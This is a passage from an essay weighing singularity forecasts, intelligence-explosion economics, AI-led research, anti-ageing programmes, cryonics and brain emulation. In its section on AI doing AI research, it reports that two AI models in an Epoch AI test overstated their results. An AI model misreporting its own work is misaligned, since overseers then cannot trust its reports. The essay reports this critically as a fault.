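Even if the milestones are real, two different curves fit them. Modis calculates that on an exponential curve the next ones should have come in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. Each gap is a little less than half the one before, so infinitely many milestones would have arrived by about 2023. On the other curve, change peaks in the 1990s and then slows, and the next milestones come in 2033 and 2078. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis later found that none of the milestones due by 2018 had appeared, and concluded that the slowing curve was right. But he also decides what counts as a milestone. He suggests that the one due in 2033 may be a cluster of achievements that includes AI, and much of that cluster has already arrived.

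His main argument is that exponential growth in nature always turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. Growth of this kind is proportional both to what has already grown and to the room that remains, like the number of rabbits in a fenced field. The formula is:

X = M/(1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ is the date when growth is halfway there, and a sets the steepness. Long before t₀, the curve is almost exactly exponential. When X has reached 1% of the ceiling, the matching exponential is only 1% higher. At 13% of the ceiling it is 15% higher, and at the halfway point it is twice as high. With ordinary noise in the data, a forecaster can't detect the ceiling until X has covered a good part of the distance to it.

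Modis tries to get around this with a rule of thumb. He thinks a growing thing can't seriously affect society until it has reached roughly a tenth of its final size, just as a seedling that small can still be eaten by rabbits. Kurzweil believes several technologies are now at the "knee" of their curves, where they start to transform society. If so, Modis argues, they can grow by a factor of 14 at most, far too little for a singularity.

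The rule fails for computers. Offices were already full of them in 1989, when Intel's leading chip had 1.2 million transistors. Thorstad gives 114 billion for the best circuits of 2022. That figure is for a processor that joins two chips, but each still has more than 40,000 times as many transistors as the 1989 chip. Modis's own work also shows how unreliable it is to predict a ceiling from early data. When he fits an S-curve to the world's population since the time of Christ, it levels off at 1.75 trillion people, about 160 times the UN's figure.

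Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but expects a new technology to take over as the old one levels off. One of Modis's examples now supports Kurzweil. American oil production closely followed an S-curve until about 2010, and then fracking took it to record levels. Modis replies that a series of small S-curves forms part of a larger one, which must level off too. He is surely right in the long run, because physics sets limits, but we can't tell from his argument whether the limit lies just above human intelligence or far beyond it.

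An exponential curve also has no knee, since rescaling the vertical axis moves the apparent bend to a different date. The writer Kevin Kelly similarly objected that a singularity will look near from every point on the curve. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) replied that he meant an event horizon, not a point of infinity. This answers the charge of bad mathematics, but the date still depends on the threshold he chose.

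### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves gave a more specific reason to expect a slowdown. They argued in "The Singularity Isn't Near" (*MIT Technology Review*) that the more scientists learn about the brain, the more complicated they find it, and called this the complexity brake.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out the argument. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and Allen saw three ways to get the software. Scientists could come to understand the brain in detail, but they had barely begun, and breakthroughs such as the discovery of neuroplasticity came irregularly. They could copy a brain from scans, but they would still need to know how each part behaves. Or engineers could build something equivalent from scratch, but AI research was far from this and didn't seem to be speeding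 up. Allen concluded that none of the three was likely to succeed by 2045.

Kurzweil answered in the same magazine later that month. He said unpredictable events can add up to a predictable total, as the motions of individual gas molecules add up to a steady pressure. He denied that software was standing still, and cited a standard planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster machines accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 43,000. He also argued that the brain can't be endlessly complicated, because the genome that specifies it compresses to about 50 million bytes, less than many commercial programs.

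Kurzweil's best point was about software. His point about the genome is weaker, because a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand. AI Impacts thought Allen hadn't given enough evidence that progress was too slow, and that the question needed comparable measurements of progress in brain science and AI.

Fifteen years later, Allen's complexity brake still seems to slow neuroscience, but it didn't hold back AI. Engineers took the third route, which he had considered least, and trained large neural networks without first understanding the brain. Kurzweil was wrong about the route too, since he expected much of the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain.

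### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Economists have measured something like Allen's brake across many fields. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. If a field keeps growing at the same percentage rate while its research staff expands, each researcher must be contributing less.

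Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity was falling nearly everywhere they looked. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85% of the firms they examined. New fields might have made up for the exhaustion of old ones, so they also looked at the whole American economy. They estimated research effort by dividing spending on research and similar work by the wages of highly educated men. Since the 1930s, effort had risen 23-fold, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41.

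These figures refute the idea that progress accelerates by itself. Moore's law lasted because companies kept hiring more researchers. But the figures don't settle whether an intelligence explosion is possible, because in an explosion the AI systems would do research themselves. That depends on how much harder each improvement makes the next one, compared with how much extra research effort it provides.

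Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each doubling took only about 14% more researchers than the one before. If each doubling had also doubled the number of AI researchers available for the next, research effort would have grown much faster than the difficulty of each doubling, and progress would have sped up.

The opposite is true for the economy as a whole. Productivity rose about 3.5-fold over the period, while research became 41 times less productive. Each doubling of productivity therefore made further progress roughly eight times harder, and doubling the number of researchers would not have been nearly enough to offset this.

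So the answer depends on which of these AI research resembles. The writer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, suspects it resembles the second, and that a mind of intelligence 2 is more than twice as hard to make as a mind of intelligence 1. He may be right, but nobody can check this because there is no unit of intelligence.

### Thorstad's objections and the best reply

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes only the assumption about how machine intelligence would grow. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks a claim like this needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives four reasons to expect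 growth to slow instead.

The first is that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, and argues that replacing the fishermen with machines doesn't put the fish back. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new American drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s.

He also expects bottlenecks. However much engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process, the whole runs at most ten times faster if they can't speed up the rest. Physical limits are a related problem, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. New chip factories also cost billions of dollars.

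Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best circuits increased 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but it would be strange to call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

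This last argument is weaker than it looks, because the result depends on the scale used to measure progress. In chess's Elo rating system, every extra 400 points multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to the opponent's by ten. A program that gains 400 points a decade is improving linearly in rating but exponentially in that ratio, and neither scale is the true measure of intelligence.

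Thorstad is more convincing when he rebuts the opposing arguments. Chalmers supported his claim that small gains in intelligence bring large gains in design by pointing out that Alan Turing designed a computer while an average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. The example also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and designed no computers. Bostrom argued that an AI could improve quickly, for instance by reading a whole library. Thorstad agrees, but a few quick gains of this kind don't add up to sustained growth.

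The best answer comes from *Rebooting the singularity* (2025), by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini. They separate a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar position. It calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI can do in ways that matter for safety.

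This seems right. Thorstad argues against the claim that growth will continue until machines exceed us in intelligence as far as we exceed mice. Someone can worry about losing control of AI after much less growth, such as five years of progress in a single year. Even if ideas became harder to find and growth eventually stopped, that would not make the next few years safe.

The strong version rests on the condition described above. Davidson and Kirk-Giannini assume that doubling computing power roughly doubles research effort. Kirk-Giannini defends this with a thought experiment about Ava, a talented researcher. A company that hires a hundred more people has to accept less and less talented ones, but if it could copy Ava a hundred times, every copy would be as talented as she is. A commenter on the paper replied that a firm staffed entirely by Avas would be a "literal groupthink factory",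 in which everyone had the same blind spots. Both have a point, because copies help most when there are many separate experiments to run and least when the whole field has the wrong idea.

### Scoring the forecasts

Kurzweil has made more dated predictions than almost anyone else, so his record is the easiest to check. In 2010 he graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009, most of them from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He rated 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, meaning they came true within a year or two, or 86% in all. He rated only three simply wrong.

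Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, arranged independent gradings of the book's forecasts. He split them into separate statements and asked volunteers to rate each one on a five-point scale from true to false.

| Grader | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% entirely or essentially correct |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2013 | 172 predictions for 2009 | Roughly half true or weakly true |
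| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | 105 predictions for 2019 | More than half false |

Armstrong recruited his volunteers largely through *LessWrong*, where readers tend to take the singularity seriously, so hostility probably doesn't explain the gap between their ratings and Kurzweil's own. Kurzweil rated his predictions generously. For example, he had expected people in 2009 to create most of their text by dictating to a computer, but they still type. Getting half of such specific forecasts right ten years ahead is impressive, but he did much worse at twenty years, and his case for a singularity in 2045 depends on long-range forecasts.

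Using his formula for hardware, Kurzweil projected that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in about 2023. Nvidia's best consumer graphics card of late 2022 cost about $1,600 and did about 8 × 10¹³ standard calculations per second. That is 5 × 10¹³ for $1,000, or about 1/200 of his projection. With the less precise arithmetic that AI systems often use, the figure is about 1/25. But because his curve is so steep, the hardware was only about seven years behind his schedule by the first measure and about four by the second.

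Kurzweil's most famous forecast is human-level AI by 2029, and it looks far more plausible now than when he made it. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see such AI before 2040. Thorstad cites a survey in which the typical leading AI researcher gave it a 50% chance by 2050. But 2029 is still three years away, and Kurzweil's standard is demanding, since he requires an AI that can do everything any human can.

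Sceptics make fewer dated predictions, which protects them from this kind of test. Most AI researchers still dismissed the idea of an intelligence explosion, according to Markoff (2016), but few of them gave a date by which its absence would prove them right. Modis is a creditable exception. Gary Marcus also took a clear position in his March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". According to Soft Machines, Becker is emphatic that language models can't develop into AGI in the older sense, with agency and consciousness.

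The mathematical results of 2026 are the hardest test of such claims. Besides the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, AI systems proved the Unique Games Conjecture in October. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximations is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. In November they proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described both results on his blog. The Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, was also proved with AI in November.

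| Sceptical forecast | How it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Modis, 2012: transistor counts will rise less than eightfold before levelling off | Wrong. Counting from the 3.1 billion transistors of Intel's Poulson chip, the limit would be about 25 billion. |
| Modis, 2012: internet use outside America and the EU will level off at 33% | Wrong. About two-thirds of the world's people were online by 2024. |
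| Modis, 2012: American economic growth will slow steadily from 2013 | Wrong so far. It averaged about 2.5% a year from 2013 to 2024, against 1.8% from 2000 to 2013. |
| Allen and Greaves, 2011: no human-level AI by 2045 | Open, but AI has improved much faster than they expected. |
| Marcus, 2022: deep learning is hitting a wall | Wrong about the years that followed. |
| Becker, 2025: language models can't become AGI with agency and consciousness | Partly untestable. Models now pursue long tasks by themselves, but people set the goals. |

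Becker's prediction has survived best because it is the hardest to check. A proof is no evidence that the machine behind it is conscious.

Believers in the singularity tend to expect advances too early, as Good and Yudkowsky did, while sceptics tend to expect progress to stop just beyond what machines can already do. The sceptics' errors about AI are more recent. They are a reason to distrust the next claim that progress is about to stop, but they don't show that it is about to explode.

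### AI doing AI research

Anthropic has published figures on AI self-improvement. In an October 2026 securities filing, it reported that its AI model, Claude, wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. In a September post, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

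The code figures are probably accurate, since companies face legal penalties for false statements in such filings. But 45 times as much code doesn't mean 45 times as much progress, because engineers who can get code with almost no effort will ask for a lot more of it, including code that hardly matters.

The 26% figure is more relevant but less certain, because Anthropic based it on ratings from its own models. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and everything else stayed the same, research would go only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast. The rise from under 1% within six months is therefore more important than the current level. If it continues, the remaining human work will soon be the main limit on research speed.

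A test by the research group Epoch AI suggests otherwise. In October 2026 it reported that it had given two models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results, which would be a serious fault in an unsupervised researcher. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, and they already knew about the human method.

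One test of one method can't show what AI researchers will be able to do next year. Still, the result fits Anthropic's figures, since Claude can write most of the code and lead much of the routine research while people still have most of the ideas that make the next model much better. The result also counts against Patel's hope that persistent trial and error will be enough, because these models could run experiments and still found little.

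Economists have tried to estimate whether an explosion would follow once AI did all the research. The usual measure, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Progress speeds up only if r is above 1, meaning that the returns to research outweigh its rising difficulty. In August 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They estimated about a 60% chance that such software progress would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years into one.

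The evidence behind such numbers is thin. *Rebooting the singularity* borrowed an estimate for linear programming, the field of Kurzweil's example. A reader pointed out that the draft gave 1.51 where the original table had 1.077, and that a misplaced decimal point had changed the bottom of the range from 0.82 to 0.082. Kirk-Giannini acknowledged errors and said he had meant to use a simpler calculation that gave 1.66. All three central figures are above 1, but the corrected range, 0.82 to 2.42, extends below it.

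These estimates also depend on an assumption about computing power. AI researchers need chips for their experiments, and a million of them sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting. In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to test whether extra researchers can make up for scarce chips. In one version of their model, extra researchers could, which makes an explosion plausible. But when the model allowed for the growing size of the most advanced experiments, the shortage of chips held back progress, and an explosion is then unlikely at least until companies can build more.

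### Telling an explosion from fast growth

A machine can be superhuman at something without starting a singularity. Chess computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s, but none has designed a better chess computer. The mathematical proofs are far more impressive, but they too are evidence of how capable the models are, not of how fast they are improving their successors. In Eden's terms, a singularity requires acceleration and a break as well as superhuman intelligence. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, likewise treats the singularity as a claim about growth rates.

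Speed alone doesn't distinguish the two kinds of growth. Suppose AI in one world doubles in efficiency every six months forever. In another, the first doubling takes a year, and each later one takes 25% less time than the one before. The first world's AI stays ahead for nearly three and a half years and improves faster for most of that time. But the second world's doublings all fit within four years, however many there are, so its AI is far ahead a few months later.

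Sanders notes that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold, but several measurements would help show whether a singularity is under way. The most direct is the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability. If that amount halves in less and less time, progress is accelerating. Researchers would also have to allow for the money and chips that companies add, since an industry that doubles its spending every year can speed up without any feedback from AI.

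Testers could measure the feedback directly by giving the same unsolved research problem to people alone, to AI alone and to both together, with equal computing budgets, and repeating the trial with new problems every few months. Epoch AI's test is a first step, though its trouble with the newer models shows that the human method has to stay secret. If AI alone went from 15% of the human gain to several times the human gain within a year, Thorstad's doubts would be much harder to defend.

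Companies could also track whether people or AI thought of the improvements in each new model. Counting lines of code is a poor substitute, because one good idea may save more computing power than a million lines of routine work. If AI supplied most of the gains and equally large improvements came at ever shorter intervals without more chips, an explosion would have begun. If AI supplied most of the gains but the intervals stayed the same, ideas would be getting harder to find about as fast as AI was getting better at finding them.

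## Whether ageing can be defeated and minds copied

An AI system might one day design a drug against ageing in an afternoon, but researchers would still have to wait to find out whether the people who took it lived longer. Most of the transhumanists' promises about the body face delays of this kind, and they also depend on one another. In Spicer's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil expected diet and supplements to keep people healthy until biotechnology could stop ageing. Biotechnology would then keep them alive until robots the size of blood cells could maintain their bodies and back up their minds.

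### De Grey's repair programme

De Grey's programme, Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS), is based on the idea that normal living damages the body and that people fall ill once enough damage has built up. Most ageing researchers want to understand and slow the processes that cause the damage. De Grey thinks these processes are too tangled to adjust safely, so he would leave them alone and repair the damage periodically. According to *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging* (García-Barranquero and Pérez-González, 2025), he first listed nine kinds of damage and later merged them into seven.

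| Damage | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| Cells die and the body doesn't replace them | Supply stem cells |
| Cells multiply too much, as in cancer | Delete the genes that let them divide indefinitely |
| Worn-out cells refuse to die | Kill them |
| Mutations build up in mitochondria, which power the cell | Put spare copies of the genes in the cell's nucleus |
| Junk builds up inside cells | Add enzymes, for instance from bacteria, that digest it |
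| Junk builds up between cells | Train the immune system to clear it |
| Proteins between cells bind together and stiffen the tissue | Cut the bonds with drugs |

Some proposed repairs for ageing are drastic. One would prevent cancer by removing genes that cells need to keep dividing. Blood, skin and gut rely on dividing cells to stay healthy, so the patient would need fresh stem cells about once a decade for life.

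In November 2005, 28 specialists in the biology of ageing, led by Huber Warner, attacked de Grey's SENS programme in the journal *EMBO Reports*. They pointed out that none of the proposed treatments had ever lengthened the life of any organism. They thought it very optimistic to expect any one of them to work, and de Grey needed them all to work together in the same person. They also said that informed scientists had no respect at all for the claim that SENS would make old people young within our lifetimes. Times Higher Education's *Do you want to live to be 800?* reports that they accused him of doing their field serious harm. But soon afterwards Warner debated de Grey in public, and by the end had invited him to write up his talk for publication.

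Meanwhile, *Technology Review* offered $20,000 to any molecular biologist who could show that SENS was "so wrong that it was unworthy of learned debate". De Grey's foundation had promised half the money. Five teams entered and three met the terms, according to Live Science. In July 2006 the judges, who included the genome scientist Craig Venter, decided that nobody had won. They called SENS a collection of mostly untested hypotheses that people were free to doubt. They thought Preston Estep and his colleagues had written the most eloquent criticism but had been too quick to call the ideas pseudoscience. The magazine still paid Estep's team the $10,000 it had put up, and de Grey's foundation objected. Estep's team stood by its criticism in *Preston Estep et al. Dissent* (Estep, 2006), which noted that every team had accused de Grey of deception or misrepresentation.

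The contest settled little, because an idea can deserve debate and still be wrong. Experiments have been more useful. In 2016 Darren Baker, Jan van Deursen and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic used mice engineered so that a drug would kill their worn-out, or "senescent", cells. Mice given the drug from middle age onwards lived about a quarter longer than the others. So for one of the seven repairs, the complaint in *EMBO Reports* no longer holds, at least in mice. But in 2020 Unity Biotechnology reported that injecting a drug of this type into people's arthritic knees had worked no better than a placebo.

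A deeper objection is that damage may not be the main cause of ageing. García-Barranquero and Pérez-González cite two biologists who doubt that it is, David Gems and João Pedro de Magalhães. Gems suspects that processes which help a young animal grow and breed do harm by continuing into old age. If so, repairing the damage would not remove its cause. García-Barranquero and Pérez-González also observe that supporters of SENS often blame a lack of evidence on a lack of money. That is sometimes fair, but people can say it about any idea that hasn't worked yet.

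### What death rates can tell us

Other critics look at death records rather than cell biology. In 1990 the epidemiologist S. Jay Olshansky argued that life expectancy was highly unlikely to exceed 85. In 2024 he and his colleagues tested this prediction in *Nature Aging*, using death records from 1990 to 2019. They studied eight countries with the longest-lived populations (Japan, South Korea, Australia, Spain, Italy, France, Switzerland and Sweden), along with Hong Kong and the United States. For each population they calculated how fast life expectancy was rising, how likely a newborn was to reach 100, and how far death rates would have to fall to add one more year to life expectancy.

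According to Healio's *Advances in life expectancy have slowed* (2024), life expectancy in the eight countries and Hong Kong rose by an average of 6.5 years over the whole period. This is about 0.22 years per calendar year, less than a quarter of the rate that escape velocity requires. The gains also slowed everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*. These two were probably exceptions because their large gains came late. Even in Hong Kong, the researchers expect only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 to reach 100, compared with 3.1% and 1.3% in the United States. The study's abstract, which Medical Brief reprints, concludes that survival to 100 is unlikely to exceed 15% for women and 5% for men unless scientists can markedly slow ageing itself.

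Progress is also hard because the risk of dying rises steeply with age, by about 10% a year. Halving everyone's risk is only like making everyone seven years younger. To raise life expectancy from 85 to 120, medicine would have to cut the risk at every age to roughly 1/28 of its current level. Curing one disease would achieve far less, because old people who escape it soon get another. Even a complete cure for cancer would add only about three years to American life expectancy.

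William Mair, who studies ageing at Harvard, accepts these findings but does not share the pessimism. In *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2024), he points out that nobody was treating people to slow ageing itself between 1990 and 2019. Death rates from those years therefore show how far ordinary medicine can extend life, but not whether a new kind of treatment would do more. He worries that people will read the study as proof that lives cannot be extended further and stop funding ambitious research.

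Mair is right, and Olshansky's team largely agrees, since they write that the limits they found are not brick walls. Their study is a good argument against extrapolating from past gains, as Amodei did when he suggested lifespan could double again, but it isn't evidence against the possibility of an effective treatment. The same caution applies to *Probabilistic forecasting of maximum human lifespan by 2100 using Bayesian population projections*, which gives an 89% chance that somebody will reach 126 this century and a 13% chance that somebody will reach 130. The forecasters thought 135 extremely unlikely, but they assumed that the very old would keep dying at about the current rates.

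### Kurzweil's moving date

Kurzweil has given several dates for longevity escape velocity.

| When he said it | Date he gave | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| July 2009 | 2024 | 15 |
| March 2024 | 2029 | 5 |
| Mid-2024, in *The Singularity Is Nearer* | 2030 | 6 |
| June 2026 | 2032 | 6 |

The 2009 forecast comes from his interview with Spicer. Kurzweil was then 61 and said tests put his biological age in the early forties. He gave the 2029 date at a festival in Texas. *Machines of Loving Grace* recounts that he also told the audience there that some of them would "absolutely" live for five hundred years. The 2030 date is in Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024), and the latest, 2032, is in The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* (2026). He may have started using 2032 earlier, since it also appears in *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of updates from 2022 to 2025.

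In the seventeen years since 2009, the date has moved back by only eight years, so it is now nine years closer. Since 2024, however, it has moved back by about a year each year.

Kurzweil expects computers to generate millions of possible treatments by 2030 and test them on "simulated humans", which would replace years of trials. AI can help researchers find promising drugs. But to predict what a drug will do to a person over twenty years of ageing, a simulation needs data from people who have taken similar drugs for a long time, and hardly any such data exist.

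### Trials so far

The most impressive results are still in mice. In 2025 a team at the Max Planck Institute for Biology of Ageing in Cologne reported that two existing drugs, rapamycin and trametinib, together lengthened the median lifespan of mice by about 30%. Both drugs suppress signals that make cells grow.

Rapamycin has done much less in people so far. In the PEARL trial, also published in 2025, 114 people aged 50 to 85 completed 48 weeks on either one of two low weekly doses or a placebo. The main measure, fat around the internal organs, didn't change significantly, but women on the higher dose gained lean tissue and reported less pain. Other researchers use "epigenetic clocks", which estimate biological age from chemical marks on DNA. Among 777 Swiss people aged 70 or over, three years of omega-3 supplements slowed several of these clocks by about three to four months. Nobody yet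 knows whether slowing a clock also delays death.

Better evidence on deaths comes from semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity. In a trial published in 2023, 17,604 overweight people with heart disease took semaglutide or a placebo for about three years. Those on semaglutide were 19% less likely to die of any cause. This one-time gain is like becoming two years younger. Escape velocity would require another gain of that size every two years, in healthy people as well as sick ones.

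AI has also designed drugs that are now in trials. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which the lungs become scarred. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on the placebo. Sanders reports that in September 2026 Insilico announced the first patient in a larger trial, which should enrol 320 people for 52 weeks. The early result is encouraging, though each group had fewer than twenty patients. The disease mostly affects older people, but treating it is not the same as slowing ageing.

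Partial reprogramming is more ambitious. Scientists switch on genes that make an adult cell behave like a younger one, and try to stop before the cell turns back into a stem cell. According to The News International, Life Biosciences planned to start the first human trial in 2026, using a virus to carry three such genes into eyes with nerve damage. Another company, NewLimit, says it has a prototype drug that makes some human cells younger. Gefen (2026) notes in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* that most such work is still at an early stage, and that much of it targets particular diseases of old age.

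Jones is discouraged by the results so far. He writes in Soft Machines that none of the brain diseases of old age can be cured and that American life expectancy is lower than in 2005. There is still no cure for these diseases, but the claim about life expectancy is out of date. Life expectancy recovered after the pandemic and reached a record 79 years in 2024, according to the US government.

Olshansky dismisses the idea of escape velocity but thinks drugs might slow ageing. In November 2026 he explained to *Popular Mechanics* how researchers could show that a drug does this. According to a summary of the interview by the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal (2026), they would have to count deaths from all causes, because a person saved from one disease may soon die of another. They would also need to compare the people treated with a similar untreated group. Proving that a drug adds twenty years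 of life would take decades.

Experiments on mice could give an earlier sign of whether ageing can be defeated. De Grey's current organisation, the LEV Foundation, aims to add at least a year to the lives of mice that are already 18 months old, which would roughly double the time they have left. Its first large trial, with about 1,000 mice and four treatments, didn't achieve this. If a later trial succeeds and other laboratories repeat the result, de Grey's programme will deserve much more confidence. For Kurzweil's date to be right, death rates among older people would still have to start falling by about 10% a year.

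### Cryonics and brain preservation

People who expect to die too soon can try cryonics, whose success depends on how much of the brain survives the cold. When tissue freezes slowly, ice forms between the cells first. The remaining liquid becomes saltier and draws water out of the cells. The cells shrink, their membranes tear, and the growing ice crystals push the tissue apart.

Cryonics companies therefore try to avoid ice. They replace the blood with chemicals that make tissue set like glass when it cools, a process called vitrification, and store the body in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C. These chemicals are toxic in the amounts needed, and they shrink the brain by drawing water out of it. They also can't reach areas where blood vessels were blocked after death. Large organs tend to crack as they get colder.

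Vitrification has worked on small organs and thin slices of tissue. In 2023 researchers at the University of Minnesota vitrified rat kidneys, stored them for up to 100 days, warmed them and transplanted them into rats, where they worked. In 2025 Alexander German and colleagues in Erlangen vitrified and warmed thin slices of the mouse hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. Afterwards the neurons fired and their connections could still grow stronger, as they do in learning. This is better than many critics of cryonics would have expected. But the chemicals used in vitrification soak through a thin slice easily, and a human brain is thousands of times larger than a mouse's.

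Nobody has revived a mammal from these temperatures or shown that a memory survived in one. The closest result came in 2015, when the transhumanist Natasha Vita-More and the biologist Daniel Barranco taught worms to respond to a smell, vitrified and revived them, and found that they still responded.

An alternative is to fix the brain chemically before cooling it. Glutaraldehyde, a relative of formaldehyde, locks proteins in place within minutes, and the brain can then be kept in cold storage with little further change. Robert McIntyre and the cryobiologist Greg Fahy used this method on a pig's brain and won a prize from the Brain Preservation Foundation in 2018. Under an electron microscope, the connections between neurons looked intact throughout the brain.

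Fixation preserves the shapes of cells, their connections and the positions of many proteins, but loses electrical activity and many small molecules. Losing the electrical activity may not matter, because surgeons sometimes cool patients until their brains show none, and those patients wake with their memories. Fixation also stops the brain's chemistry permanently, so vitrification is the better choice for people who hope to wake up in the same body, though fixation is better for those who hope for a copy. The prize-winning method has to begin at the moment of death, whereas cryonics patients often wait hours to be preserved.

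In a 2025 survey of 312 neuroscientists by Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, the typical respondent gave about a 40% chance that a preserved brain's structure would be enough, in theory, to emulate it. That is surprisingly high for an idea many people treat as a joke. Researchers could test part of it without reviving anything, by teaching two groups of mice different things, preserving their brains, and asking another laboratory to work out from structure alone which mouse had learned what. Success would make cryonics with fixation look much more reasonable, while repeated failure even with excellent maps of the brains would make it look much less so.

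### Why a wiring diagram isn't a working brain

To upload a mind, scientists would need to know what to copy. The obvious starting point is the connectome, a map of every neuron and connection in a brain. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, and the largest complete maps so far contain only a tiny fraction of that number.

| Map | Neurons | A human brain has |
|---|---|---|
| The worm *C. elegans*, 1986 | 302 | 285 million times as many |
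| A cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, 2025 | About 84,000 | A million times as many |
| An adult fruit fly's brain, 2024 | 139,255 | 620,000 times as many |

From the complete map of a worm's neurons to that of a fly's, the number of neurons mapped doubled about every four years and four months. At that pace, a human map would arrive around 2107. This estimate is weak because it rests on only two maps, and AI is speeding up the work. That speedup is necessary because correcting the computer's errors in the fly map took about 33 person-years. At the same rate per neuron, correcting a human map would take 20 million person-years.

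Forty years after biologists published the worm's connectome, nobody can use this wiring map to build a model that reproduces everything a worm does. The map shows which neurons touch, but often not how strongly one affects another, or whether it excites or inhibits it. Neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they don't touch. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues at Princeton stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. Many responses differed from what the wiring had led them to expect, partly because of these chemicals.

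Researchers have done better with the fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned its connectome into a simple model in which every neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. They also had to predict which chemical each neuron releases. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts became active. Experiments on real flies confirmed most of the model's predictions that they tested.

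In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated fly body, which walked, groomed itself and fed. Eon's video of what it called an embodied brain emulation spread widely. The work is an advance, but only a small number of the model's neurons steered the body, while separate software worked out the leg movements. The model doesn't learn, and it doesn't copy any particular fly's memories.

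Before mapping the cubic millimetre of cortex, the mouse project's scientists also recorded about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. They then trained an AI model on such recordings. Without simulating the neurons' chemistry, the model could predict how they would respond to new videos. But it covers only a small part of one sense over a short time, and recording a person's neurons while they watched videos would not capture their childhood memories.

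Jones thinks emulation would need far more detail than any connectome contains. In his 2014 essay "Your Mind Will Not Be Uploaded", he argued that the brain's basic unit of computing is the molecule, not the neuron. Engineers design computer chips so that programmers can ignore the physics of each transistor and treat it as a switch. Evolution had no reason to separate software from hardware, so a change in a few proteins at a synapse may be part of a memory. Michael Hendricks, a neurobiologist quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*, similarly thinks neurons are "not just generic widgets", and that the necessary information probably exceeds all the computing power people will produce for many decades.

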